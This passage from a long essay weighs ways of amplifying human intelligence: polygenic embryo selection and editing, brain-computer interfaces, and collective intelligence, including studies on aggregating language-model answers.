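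Critics have argued that no score of this kind could do so well. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* uses a large study of siblings to estimate that common variants explain at most 14 percent of the variation in IQ within families. That would cap the gain from choosing among ten embryos at about 6 points, less than the average difference between one person's results on two tests a month apart. But the 14 percent is not corrected for measurement error in the tests. The commercial score's uncorrected figure corresponds to about 13 percent, just under that limit, and if the tests in the sibling study were equally unreliable, correcting for this would raise the cap on the gain to nearly 8 points. The two sides therefore disagree less about the numbers than they first seem to. On either estimate, the gain is at most about half a standard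 deviation.

### What companies sell

At least two American companies offer to predict embryos' intelligence. Michigan Public's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) reports that Herasight and Nucleus Genomics predict IQ, while Orchid Health only calculates health risks. Screening can cost up to $50,000, and IVF costs thousands more. The companies said in May that they had scored thousands of embryos and helped create dozens, possibly hundreds, of babies. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026) reports that Nucleus was still offering intelligence predictions in December.

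Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026) says Nucleus projects a difference of 14.3 points among ten embryos. This is almost certainly the gap between the highest and the lowest. The gain over a random embryo would then be half that, or about 7 points, close to the result for the commercial score above. If heritability is one half, a gain of 14.3 points over a random embryo would exceed what even a perfect genetic score could achieve.

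Medical bodies object to choosing embryos by polygenic score. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics holds that the scores are not yet reliable enough, and its former president Susan Klugman told NPR that this is especially true of complicated traits like IQ. Porneso (2026) reports in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that professional organizations consider the promise of smarter children premature and reckless, but that scientists are divided. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, a 2026 study of breast cancer scores, advises against using such screening on its own for disease.

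A polygenic score doesn't need major genetic markers, since thousands of tiny effects can add up to a useful prediction. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* correctly notes that intelligence has no major markers, but this objection is weaker than it sounds. A better objection is that nobody has compared selected children with unselected ones. The evidence comes from siblings born in the ordinary way, and the first baby from polygenic selection was born only in 2020.

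The scores also work less well for people of other ancestries, because most of the underlying data come from people of European descent. The commercial score kept only 66 percent of its effect among African Americans.

### Iterated selection

A single round of selection can only pick the luckiest of the combinations that two parents happen to produce. Breeders of plants and animals get much further by crossing the winners and selecting again, but in humans each round would take decades. Iterated embryo selection would do the breeding in a laboratory:

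1. Score a number of embryos and choose the best.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into sperm and eggs.
3. Cross the sperm and eggs to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the changes are large enough, then implant the final embryos.

Shulman described the idea in 2009 and developed it with Bostrom in the 2014 paper. A commenter on *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection* found the same idea in a 1998 paper by Haley and Visscher. Shulman and Bostrom thought the second step might take six months or less, so ten rounds could take about five years.

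If every round added 4.6 points, as in the example above, ten rounds would add 46. The real total would probably be lower, because favorable variants become common among the remaining embryos, leaving less variation to select from. The score also becomes less accurate. Many of the variants it counts have no effect themselves but tend to be inherited together with ones that do, and each round of crossing breaks up some of those pairs.

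Shulman and Bostrom also pointed out that crossing close relatives brings harmful recessive variants together, so the process needs either many donors or some rounds devoted to removing those variants. With many donors, the resulting children would be only distantly related to the couple raising them, which most parents would probably dislike.

### Eggs and sperm from stem cells

According to EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*, the main technical obstacle to iterated selection is the second step, making sperm and eggs from stem cells. Researchers have done this in mice. In 2016, Katsuhiko Hayashi's group in Japan reported growing mouse eggs from stem cells entirely in the laboratory, and some developed into fertile pups. Human cells are harder to work with, and a method that only sometimes produces healthy mice is far from safe enough for conceiving children.

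According to Benson-Tilsen, the difficulty lies in the cell's epigenetic state, the chemical marks that help determine which genes are active. Sperm and eggs carry particular patterns of these marks. A cell with an ideal genome could still fail to develop, or develop badly, if its marks are wrong. Nobody fully understands which patterns are needed or how to produce them.

Lab-grown eggs would be useful even without repeated rounds of selection, because couples could choose from hundreds of embryos instead of five. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimated that this would add one to two standard deviations in practice. The upper end looks too optimistic on the assumptions used here, since selecting from 1,000 embryos with a perfect polygenic score would add only about 1.6 standard deviations.

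### Editing many variants

Editing would change an embryo's DNA directly, so parents wouldn't need a large number of embryos. *Embryo editing for intelligence*, a set of rough notes, describes this as an important advantage over selection. Editing could also add rare variants that neither parent carries, or correct the small harmful mutations that everyone has, a process Bostrom called "spell-checking".

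Babies have already been born from embryos edited with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. Raising intelligence would take many more changes. If 10,000 variants affected IQ equally, both versions of each were equally common, and heritability were one half, replacing one copy of an unfavorable version would add about 0.15 points. A gain of 15 points would then take 100 correct changes. Real variants differ in their effects, so starting with those that have the largest effects would reduce the number, but probably not to a handful.

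Editing would also have to change the variants that actually affect intelligence. Selection works even if a variant merely accompanies the real cause, because the embryo inherits both. Editing the accompanying variant does nothing, and researchers usually don't know which variants are the causes. Every additional cut also risks damaging the DNA elsewhere. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos*, Herasight's Anomaly says that editing many variants at once "may be quite a few years away". Herasight sells embryo selection, so it has some interest in saying so, but the technical obstacles are real.

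Other proposals would replace whole chromosomes or write a genome from scratch. Complete control over the sequence would remove the limit on the number of changes. Researchers would still have to know which sequence to write, and the finished cell would need the right epigenetic marks.

### Enhancing adults

Methods that work on adults would avoid most of the wait for children to grow up, and adults can consent. But genes probably have much of their effect on intelligence while the brain is developing, so editing an adult's brain cells would come too late to change that part. Many cells would also never receive the edits. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit for adult brain editing is a gain of two to three standard deviations, though nobody has shown any gain in people.

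Researchers are testing stem cell transplants into the brain to treat Parkinson's disease by replacing lost neurons. But replacing lost neurons is easier than improving a healthy brain. An adult brain has already organized itself around the neurons it has, and badly connected new ones could make it work worse.

A small number of signaling molecules might switch on large sets of genes, as hormones do, and so give adults back a child's capacity to learn. However, the adult brain may have permanently lost some of the connections that made childhood learning possible.

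Besides speed, adult methods have the important advantage that researchers could try a treatment, measure the result within months or years, and improve it. An error in a genetic score, by contrast, might not show until the children grew up.

### From a higher IQ to superintelligence

Bostrom thought genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member was smarter than anyone who has ever lived. Benson-Tilsen illustrates how this might begin with a genetic score that explains a ninth of the variation in IQ, and so has a correlation of one third with IQ. Raising an embryo's score by ten standard deviations would then raise its expected IQ by 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points.

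The estimated gain depends heavily on which correlation one uses. The relevant figure is the score's effect between siblings, because changing an embryo's genes doesn't change its family. The gain would be about 22 points with the twin study's correlation of 0.15 and about 68 points with the commercial score's 0.45.

All three numbers depend on the relationship staying linear far beyond the observed range. There is some evidence for this within the normal range. The twin study found no sign that the scores worked differently at the extremes, and Karavani and colleagues mention an extraordinarily tall basketball player whose genetic score for height was more than four standard deviations above average. But one tall man is weak evidence about height, and is no evidence about whether a brain built from ten standard deviations' worth of favorable variants would work. Some variants may do the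 same job, so that having all of them is no better than having half.

Genetic effects on intelligence can also be puzzling even within the normal range. The Infinitesimal reports that, in an analysis of British data, the direct effects of variants on a person's cognitive ability were negatively correlated (−0.59) with the apparent effects of the same variants in the parents. It suggests that a flaw in the data is more likely than a real biological effect. Still, anyone planning to multiply these effects tenfold should want to know what explains the correlation.

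Selection for intelligence could also harm other traits. Carmi Lab warns that genetic variants for higher IQ tend to go with higher risks of anorexia and autism. The study of the commercial score found no substantial harms, and higher scores went with slightly fewer autistic symptoms. However, it measured psychological traits in an American study that recruited children at ages 9 and 10, when few would have developed anorexia. A harm too small to notice there could become serious under strong selection. If each standard deviation increase in the score worsened some trait by 0.03 standard deviations, an increase of ten standard deviations would worsen it by 0.3.

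If everything worked, today's best selection would add 7.3 IQ points, raising the number of people with an IQ of at least 160 among 100,000 babies from about 3 to about 22. The effect would be negligible, because roughly 4,000 such people would be born worldwide each year anyway if IQ followed the same bell curve everywhere. A gain of 50 points would raise the number per 100,000 to about 25,000, and around a dozen of them would be more than seven standard deviations above today's average, a level that probably nobody has ever reached.

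One such person would still lack breadth, but a community of them might become a collective superintelligence if it worked together well. Vinge's dog example is a weaker objection to such a community than to a crowd of ordinary people, because its members would also think better. But the bell curve is only an assumption at such high levels of intelligence, where IQ is no longer a usable scale.

A participant in the *SRG 4* discussion adapted a famous argument about machines to people. An "ultraintelligent person" could far surpass everyone else in all intellectual activities, including improving people, and so could produce even better people, who could do the same. The argument works about as well for people as it does for machines, but each generation would have to grow up before it could produce the next.

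### The wait for a generation

A child from an embryo chosen today will be born in 2027 and turn 20 in 2047. Very gifted people sometimes do important research at that age, but most need several more years of training. The first child born through polygenic selection is now six. Iterated selection would take longer because the method doesn't exist yet. If laboratories could do it safely in 2036 and finished the first embryos five years later, the children would begin research in the 2060s.

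More intelligence could shorten a person's training but not most of their childhood. More rounds of selection in the laboratory wouldn't shorten childhood either. They would improve the genetic score, but no one would know whether it still predicted intelligence until the children had grown up. Parents and regulators would have good reason to wait for those results before going further, and each wait would add decades. Methods that work on adults would be faster, but even an adult who suddenly became much more intelligent might need about ten years to master a new field and contribute to it.

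## Connecting brains to computers

A brain implant, unlike a change to an embryo, can go into an adult, so its effects could show within months. Existing brain-computer interfaces help people who can't speak or move. Some companies developing them also hope to join human minds to AI. Vinge thought this could lead to superhuman intelligence, but Bostrom thought it probably wouldn't.

### How an interface reads and writes

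Neurons signal to each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes. An electrode in the brain picks up spikes from nearby neurons, and software called a decoder looks for patterns that correspond to what the person is trying to do.

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the most capable systems. Its user is a man with paralysis and badly slurred speech from ALS, a disease of the nerve cells that control movement. Surgeons placed four 64-electrode arrays in the brain region that controls the speech muscles. When he tries to speak, a decoder estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sound he is attempting. Language models then find the most likely words from a vocabulary of more than 125,000, and the system can speak them in a synthetic copy of his former voice. Other decoders move a cursor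 and click when he imagines moving his hand.

The system reads attempted actions, which is much easier than reading thoughts in general. To train the decoder, researchers show him a sentence, ask him to say it and record his brain activity, so they know the correct output for every example. He also sees the result on a screen and can correct it. A vague doubt about a proof would be much harder to decode, because neither the researchers nor the person having it could say exactly what the decoder should produce.

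An electrode writes to the brain by passing a small current that makes nearby neurons fire. This can produce simple sensations, such as a touch or a spot of light. The brain areas for touch and vision form rough maps of the skin and the visual field, so an engineer can choose roughly where the sensation will appear. But nobody knows which neurons to stimulate to make a person understand a theorem.

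### What implants can do now

Speech decoding has improved quickly. The figures below come from the 2026 review *Brain-to-Language Decoding* and from Card and colleagues. Each row describes a single participant, and the last three rows describe the same man. Word error rate is roughly the share of words the system gets wrong.

| Year | Vocabulary | Words per minute | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
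| 2021 | 50 | 15 | 25.6% |
| 2023 | 1,024 | 78 | 25.5% |
| 2023 | 125,000 | 62 | 23.8% |
| 2024 | 125,000 | 32 | 2.5% |
| 2026, mouthing words silently | 125,000 | 50 | 3.5% |
| 2026, trying to speak aloud | 125,000 | 31 | under 1% |

Card and colleagues report that their participant averaged 56 words per minute in everyday use, but his accuracy of above 99 percent comes from separate tests in which he tried to say prompted sentences aloud. In everyday use, he came to prefer mouthing words silently because it took less effort. He rated 53 percent of his 183,060 everyday sentences completely correct and 26 percent mostly correct, and he corrected another 13 percent himself. The other 8 percent were wrong. He still used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years and kept a full-time job.

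Error rates mean little without the size of the vocabulary. In *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Jayalath, Ballyk and Parker Jones (2026) propose a measure that accounts for both. It multiplies the information a system conveys about the words it supports, in bits, by the chance that the user's intended word is among them. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a user might want any of 1,000 equally likely words, a system that decodes 50 of them perfectly conveys 0.28 bits per intended word, while one that covers all 1,000 but is right only half the time conveys 3.98 bits.

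Delay matters in conversation too. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) describes a system that starts producing a synthetic voice about a second after it detects an attempt to speak. The system reached 47.5 words per minute with a 1,024-word vocabulary. However, each test sentence had appeared in its training data about seven times on average, so it would probably do worse on new sentences.

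Writing by implant has been slower. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, cite a system that decodes intended handwriting at 90 characters, or about 18 words, per minute. Meta AI's *From Brain Waves to Words* describes Brain2Qwerty, which turns brain activity into text without surgery. Non-surgical methods generally get a weaker signal, and Jayalath and colleagues report that recent non-surgical speech decoders use vocabularies of only 50 to 250 words.

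Sending signals into the nervous system is less advanced. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, cites an experiment in which artificial touch sensations improved control of a robotic arm. Zheng and Meister were scathing about electrodes in the retina, noting that after decades of work all the patients remained legally blind and the major companies had closed. But in a 2025 trial of PRIMA, a newer retinal chip for people with macular degeneration, 26 of the 32 people tested after a year could read noticeably more of an eye chart. The chip replaces lost light-sensitive cells, and the patient's own visual system still interprets the signals.

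### The case for a faster channel

Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, has said that its long-term purpose is to make people "symbiotic with AI". He thinks people can't communicate fast enough through their fingers. With a fast enough connection, a person might use a computer's memory and calculating power as their own. Bostrom lists perfect recall and fast arithmetic among the hoped-for benefits.

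I find the argument from convenience stronger than the argument from speed.

 

Someone who needs the product of two long numbers has to open a program, type them in and read the answer, and may lose their train of thought. If the answer came to mind as easily as the answer to 7 × 8, they could use it in the middle of reasoning they would otherwise never attempt. As with Engelbart's typewriter, a small saving of effort could change how a person works. This kind of help requires transferring very little data, but the machine has to put answers into the brain, which is what brain-computer interfaces do worst.

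### Surgery, eyes and hands

Bostrom objected that implants carry substantial health risks. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) lists wound and neurological complications, side effects of stimulation, and the loss of functions that users depend on. The studies are small, some overlap, and long-term follow-up is incomplete, so they could easily have missed uncommon complications. Someone who can't speak may reasonably accept these risks, but a healthy person has much less to gain.

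The risk of surgery should fall as surgeons gain experience and devices improve. Some devices already sit in a vein or on the brain's surface and don't penetrate brain tissue. For now, the fastest speech systems need surgery, and those with the largest vocabularies use electrodes inside the brain.

Bostrom also thought that implants would struggle to compete with the ways people already get information in and out of their brains. Zheng and Meister's method makes it possible to compare them. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so at five characters per word:

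Bits per second = words per minute × 5 / 60

The table applies this to Card and colleagues' participant and adds other figures from their study, Zheng and Meister, and Vinge's 1993 essay.

| Channel | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Handwriting implant, 90 characters per minute | 1.5 |
| Cursor implant | 2.9 |
| Speech implant, 56 words per minute | 4.7 |
| Expert typing, 120 words per minute | 10 |
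| Clear speech, 160 words per minute | 13 |
| Reading | 28–45 |
| Vinge's figure for a link that would greatly help stroke patients | 100 |
| Vinge's figure for a link through the optic nerve | about 1,000,000 |
| Capacity of the optic nerve | up to 100,000,000 |

These figures are only roughly comparable. Zheng and Meister also list an estimate of 39 bits per second for speech in 17 languages, three times the figure used here. Cursor tests measure how quickly people select targets, not how much they write.

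Patients turned out to need far less than Vinge's lower figure. Card and colleagues' participant keeps a job while communicating through his implant at about 5 bits per second. This is faster than typing on a phone, which *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* puts at 36 words per minute, but only about half as fast as expert typing.

Vinge's higher figure was a conservative estimate of the optic nerve's capacity. The nerve has about a million fibers, and if each carries 50 spikes per second at 2 bits per spike, the total is 100 megabits per second. But a healthy person's optic nerve is already in use, and a screen can send it information without surgery. Vinge recognized that adding a new path alongside the brain's existing ones would be far harder, and that a grid of high-bandwidth receivers wouldn't be enough.

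Implants have advantages such as leaving the hands free and letting people communicate silently. They are also getting faster, going from 15 words per minute in 2021 to 56 in 2026. They may eventually overtake typing, but any further gains depend on how fast the person can think of something to send.

### Ten bits per second

Bostrom suspected that the brain has other bottlenecks, which a faster interface wouldn't remove. Zheng and Meister's work supports this. They estimate that human behavior runs at about 10 bits per second, while the senses gather about a billion.

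Slow fingers don't seem to explain the difference. In a competition where people study a Rubik's Cube and then solve it blindfolded, a record holder spent about 5.5 seconds studying the cube before starting to solve it. A cube has roughly 2^65 possible arrangements, so that is a rate of 11.8 bits per second. Even imagination seems slow. In Twenty Questions, a player takes a few seconds to think of one thing out of perhaps a million, a choice worth about 20 bits.

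If the limit is in the brain, the rate at which a person can direct a machine is at most:

R = min(brain's rate, interface's rate)

If a brain is limited to 10 bits per second, raising an interface's speed from 5 to 10 bits per second doubles R, but raising it from 10 to a million doesn't increase R at all. Zheng and Meister use the term "Musk illusion" for the feeling that our inner life is much richer than we can express, and suggest that Musk could use a telephone instead of a brain implant.

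Other researchers dispute how widely the limit applies. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), Sauerbrei and Pruszynski argue that it appears to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which engages most of the nervous system's neurons. Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second, assuming 14 groups of joints with ten positions each, sampled ten times a second. This overestimates the rate of control, because a joint can't reach every position within a tenth of a second, but even a tenth of the figure would exceed 10 bits per second. Angle works for Paradromics, which makes implants and so has an interest in the answer.

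The rate may not be constant either. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* reports that it rises as a moving target becomes harder to follow. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, estimate the capacity for selecting and prioritizing information at only 3 to 4 bits per second.

The objection about movement matters a great deal for robotic limbs but less for superintelligence, since using a computer's knowledge to solve a problem mostly involves deliberate thought. Jiang raises a more relevant doubt, which is that the existing measurements all come from people using their natural bodies, so they can't rule out a faster internal stream of plans or meanings that an implant might read. But the brain also prepares words and actions that the person then rejects, so the person would have to take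 time to confirm which of the decoded thoughts they meant.

High-resolution implants would still be useful if the limit is low. Angle compares them to a traffic camera, which needs a sharp picture to read even the few characters on a license plate. A person who knows what to choose can also achieve a lot at 10 bits per second. Ashby's search for one atom in the universe takes about 243 yes-or-no answers, or about 24 seconds at that rate. The hard part is knowing which half of the universe to pick each time, and a faster connection doesn't help with that.

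### No common format for concepts

Bostrom's remaining objection was that each brain represents concepts in its own way, so there is no standard format for transferring them from one brain to another. A machine that tried to write a concept into someone's brain would face the same problem.

One reply is that brains can learn to use unfamiliar signals. Vinge thought this flexibility might make it unnecessary to choose exactly the right neurons, at least for slow connections. A participant in Card and colleagues' study controls a cursor through electrodes in a speech area. This is encouraging, but that area may already have carried signals related to hand movements.

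Another reply is that AI can learn each brain's format. This works well for reading brain activity. The speech decoder learned one man's patterns of activity, keeps adjusting as they drift, and translates them into English, a shared format. Bostrom's objection no longer seems very serious for attempted speech.

The problem remains serious for writing to the brain. To train a device that writes concepts, engineers would need examples of stimulation that made a person understand the intended concept. They could try a pattern and ask the person what it did, but the person could answer at only perhaps 10 bits per second. Even 100 electrodes that are either on or off allow about 10^30 patterns. AI could narrow the search, but it would still need some way to tell whether the person had understood.

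Skills would also be hard to transfer. Jiang points out that a pianist's brain activity would be of little use to a beginner unless it also matched the beginner's hands, muscle control and way of correcting mistakes. Stimulation might speed up the beginner's practice but would not replace it. Jiang leaves open whether facts and abstract ideas would be easier to transfer.

Vinge's proposed experiments on animal embryos would make the connection while the brain was still forming. A brain that developed with the interface might learn to use it much as it learns to use the eyes. This is probably the best version of the argument from the brain's flexibility, but in humans it would again mean waiting for a generation to grow up.

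### What companies have shown and what they intend

Neuralink has worked with more than 30 participants, but its implant is still experimental. The first participant, Noland Arbaugh, can move a cursor with his thoughts. In 2025, the company reported that Bradford Smith, its first participant with ALS, could type using brain signals. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that in November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration let the company begin a pivotal trial, whose results could support a later request to sell the device.

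These achievements are useful for people with paralysis, but controlling a cursor, as Arbaugh does, is far from merging with AI. In *The Merge*, Vance describes Musk's belief that humans and machines could become one. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Neuralink's grand vision isn't scientifically supported* points out that people have been controlling computer games through brain interfaces for over 20 years, and argues that "telepathy" with machines would be no faster than talking.

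Paradromics wants to enhance human abilities as well as restore lost ones. In January 2026, Merge Labs, co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a research plan to connect with neurons using molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes. The announcement did not include a demonstration.

### Has anyone thought better?

The speech and cursor studies measured how quickly and accurately people with paralysis could communicate. Card and colleagues' participant became much better at expressing his thoughts, but the results don't show that any participant's thinking improved.

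Experiments on memory come closer. In 2018, Robert Hampson's team in North Carolina worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. The team stimulated it with patterns based on each patient's own brain activity during successful memory tasks, and memory performance improved by more than a third. In 2022, Robert Reinhart's group in Boston applied weak currents through the scalps of people aged 65 to 88 for 20 minutes a day. After four days, they remembered more words from a list, and the benefit lasted at least a month.

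The Boston result suggests that stimulation can help some healthy older people remember better. But remembering more words is very different from understanding harder ideas, and neither experiment gave people access to a computer's memory or calculations.

A healthy person who wants to use AI would probably still do better with an ordinary device than with an implant. They can talk to an AI at about 160 words per minute and read its answers on a screen. The best speech implant in everyday use would let them send 56 words per minute, and they would still have to read or listen to the reply.

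## When groups outperform their members

Implants and genetic methods are meant to improve individual brains. Another route is to combine many unmodified brains, perhaps together with machines.

Groups can outperform their members in at least four ways. When several people estimate the weight of an ox, some guess too high and others too low, so the average is usually closer than a typical guess. Division of labor lets members work on different parts of a job at the same time. With specialization, each member also gets better at one part through practice. In a parallel search, everyone tries to solve the same problem in a different way, and the group needs only one success. If each of 50 people had an independent 5 percent chance of finding a proof, the group would have about a 92 percent chance.

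A parallel search only works if the group can recognize the right answer when someone finds it. This is easy for a formal proof but hard for a forecast. Averaging needs no such check, but it doesn't remove mistakes that the members share.

### How much averaging can add

Suppose N people each make an estimate. Their errors average zero over many questions and have variance s, which is the average squared error. Any two people's errors have correlation r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The variance of the group's average error comes from adding the N members' own variances to N(N − 1) shared terms, one for each ordered pair of members, and dividing by N²:

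Error variance of the average = [Ns + N(N − 1)rs] / N² = s(r + (1 − r)/N)

As the group grows, (1 − r)/N shrinks toward zero, but r stays the same. A group of N is therefore only as good as a smaller number of fully independent members:

Effective members = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

This never exceeds 1/r. At r = 0.3, even an unlimited group is worth only about 3.3 independent members.

| Correlation of errors (r) | 10 members are worth | 30 members are worth | Unlimited members are worth |
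|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Averaging the estimates of ten people whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 gives a more accurate result than averaging those of any number of people whose errors have a correlation of 0.3, so finding members who think differently can help more than finding more members. The formula covers only averaging, so it does not limit how well a group can do if it divides its work or can check its answers.

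### Thirty copies of one model

AI models are easy to copy, so averaging the copies' answers would be a simple way to get better ones if their errors were independent. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested this with 2.5 million answers from 15 models. The questions were Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, such as the number of piano tuners in Chicago.

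Across questions, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 copies were equivalent to about 1.1 independent estimators. The correlation for answers from different models was 0.591, so 30 of them were equivalent to about 1.65. Teams of 30 copies typically had 1.7 percent less error than a single answer. If the answers had been free of bias on each question, the reduction would have been at least 74 percent.

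The copies' answers to any one question varied independently around a value that was usually wrong. Three rounds of debate removed 93 percent of the disagreement within teams but left the shared error almost unchanged, so agreement was a misleading sign of accuracy. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6 percent compared with teams made up of copies of just one of them, but no mixture beat the most accurate model.

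These models were small and had extended reasoning switched off. Stronger models would make smaller errors, but those errors may not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models share more of their mistakes, as do models from the same developer. Fortuna and Bertalanič, however, found no clear effect of model family.

A group that can't check its answers can do worse than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent on a test of legal knowledge, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, so someone who could recognize the right answer would gain a lot from consulting all of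 them. Anyone else would have done better with the best model alone.

Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to choosing members. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives an example in which a group of models averaging 72 percent accuracy answered a question correctly, while a group averaging 81 percent got it wrong because nearly all its members made the same error. The paper also proves that choosing the most accurate models would be best if their errors were independent.

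### Is there a general intelligence of groups?

Members of most groups talk to each other, which averaging does not take into account. Some groups may be better than others at working together, whatever the task. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarize this pattern with a single factor called general intelligence. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for a similar factor in groups in *Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups*.

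"Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups" (2010) describes a study of 699 people who worked in groups of two to five on tasks such as puzzles, negotiations, moral decisions and brainstorming. One factor accounted for about 43 percent of the variation in the groups' scores. It was not strongly correlated with the average or highest intelligence of the members, but it was correlated with their average social sensitivity, how equally they took turns speaking and the proportion of women. This would be good news for intelligence amplification, because it suggests that better organization could make a group more capable at almost everything without making any member smarter.

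*The Structure of Group Task Performance* (Crede and Howardson, 2017) reexamined six samples and found that the factor explained little of the variation on many of the tasks. It also argued that two statistical artifacts might have inflated the factor. A group whose members don't try will do badly at everything, which makes scores on different tasks rise and fall together even if groups have no general ability. Members' own abilities could have the same effect. *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (Woolley, Kim and Malone, 2018) replied that the data did not support this explanation and that Crede and Howardson had misread the correlations.

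In *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, the largest analysis of the collective intelligence factor, Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021) combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups and found strong support for it. The factor also predicted how groups did on tasks outside the original tests. According to Carnegie Mellon University, how a group collaborated mattered about twice as much as its members' individual skill.

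However, Woolley and Malone were also among the researchers on that analysis. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) found that every attempt by Woolley and her associates to reproduce the factor had succeeded, while every independent attempt had partly or completely failed. Across eight samples, the factor's correlation with performance on other tasks was 0.26, so it accounted for about 7 percent of the variation. Earlier meta-analyses had found a correlation of 0.28 for the average IQ of a group's members. In the studies that measured both, the correlation for IQ was only 0.06, but most of the studies were too small to detect such correlations reliably.

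Even supporters of a general factor have revised their account. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, reanalyzed the 22 studies and found that a model with three narrower factors beneath the general one, for memory, attention and reasoning, fit the data well. Groups probably differ in some lasting ways, but the evidence for a single powerful factor is weaker than the idea's fame suggests. That evidence also comes mostly from a few people working together for an hour or two, so it is weak evidence about companies or scientific fields.

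### Fifty thousand players against one

In 1999, Garry Kasparov played a game of chess over the internet against a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. He had 12 hours for each move. The team then had a day and a half to discuss its reply and vote, and it played the move with the most votes. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

Voting can make a group worse than its members. If each of 101 voters independently chose the better of two chess moves only 40 percent of the time, the majority would choose it about 2 percent of the time. Adding voters therefore makes the group more likely to choose the wrong move in positions where that move is the tempting one. A single mistake can also lose a chess game. A team that chose a sound move 98 percent of the time would play 60 moves without an error only about 30 percent of the time.

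The World Team nevertheless played well, and Kasparov wrote that he had never put as much effort into any other game. The way the team organized itself helped a great deal. Four young players recommended moves, and one of them, 15-year-old Irina Krush, kept a tree of analysis that recorded the suggestions and refutations from the team's online forum. This saved people from repeating one another's work, and even much stronger players began sending her their ideas. Her recommendation won every vote from the 10th move to the 50th, including one where the other three advisers all preferred a different move.

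The team therefore worked more like a small research group with a large audience than like 50,000 independent judges. It surely played better than almost any of its members would have alone. It is unclear whether it played better than its strongest members would have, since several grandmasters contributed and there was only one game. The team also used chess programs, and Kasparov consulted two assistants.

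### Why pooled diagnoses worked

Combining opinions worked better in medicine. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 written case descriptions and more than 40,000 diagnoses that physicians had submitted to an online platform. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, diagnosed the same cases.

Nobody discussed the cases. Each physician or model listed one or a few possible diagnoses, most likely first, and software matched different names for the same disease. A diagnosis earned one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third and so on. The software multiplied these points by a weight based on how accurate physicians, or that particular model, had been on other cases, then added up the points for each diagnosis. Suppose a physician lists pneumonia and then heart failure,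 while a model lists heart failure and then a blood clot in the lung. With equal weights, heart failure wins with 1.5 points, even though the physician ranked pneumonia first.

Groups that included both physicians and models did better than individual physicians, individual models, or groups made up only of physicians or only of models. Adding a single physician improved every model, even though four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician.

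Combining physicians with models worked because they made different mistakes. Depending on the model, its list omitted the right diagnosis in 34 to 54 percent of cases. In 30 to 38 percent of those cases, an individual physician had named it. When both were wrong, a physician and a model were also less likely than two models to give the same wrong answer. Wrong answers were scattered across thousands of possible diseases, while the right one accumulated points. In the venture tournament described earlier, by contrast, the best investor's ranking was so similar to the leading model's that combining them added almost nothing.

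The procedure also avoided the main problem with having people review an AI's answers. The physicians never saw the models' answers, so they could not defer to wrong ones or reject right ones.

It is uncertain how much of this benefit remains. The most accurate of the five models gained least from the physicians, and today's models are far better than any of the five, so they probably make fewer mistakes that physicians could correct. The platform also chose cases partly for their teaching value. Zöller and colleagues therefore regard the gains they measured as an upper limit on what hospitals could expect.

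### Are companies and science already superintelligent?

Much larger groups than these have existed for centuries, and some writers think they already exceed human intelligence. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding how the accounts served the economy. They consider the accounting system more intelligent than the scribe.

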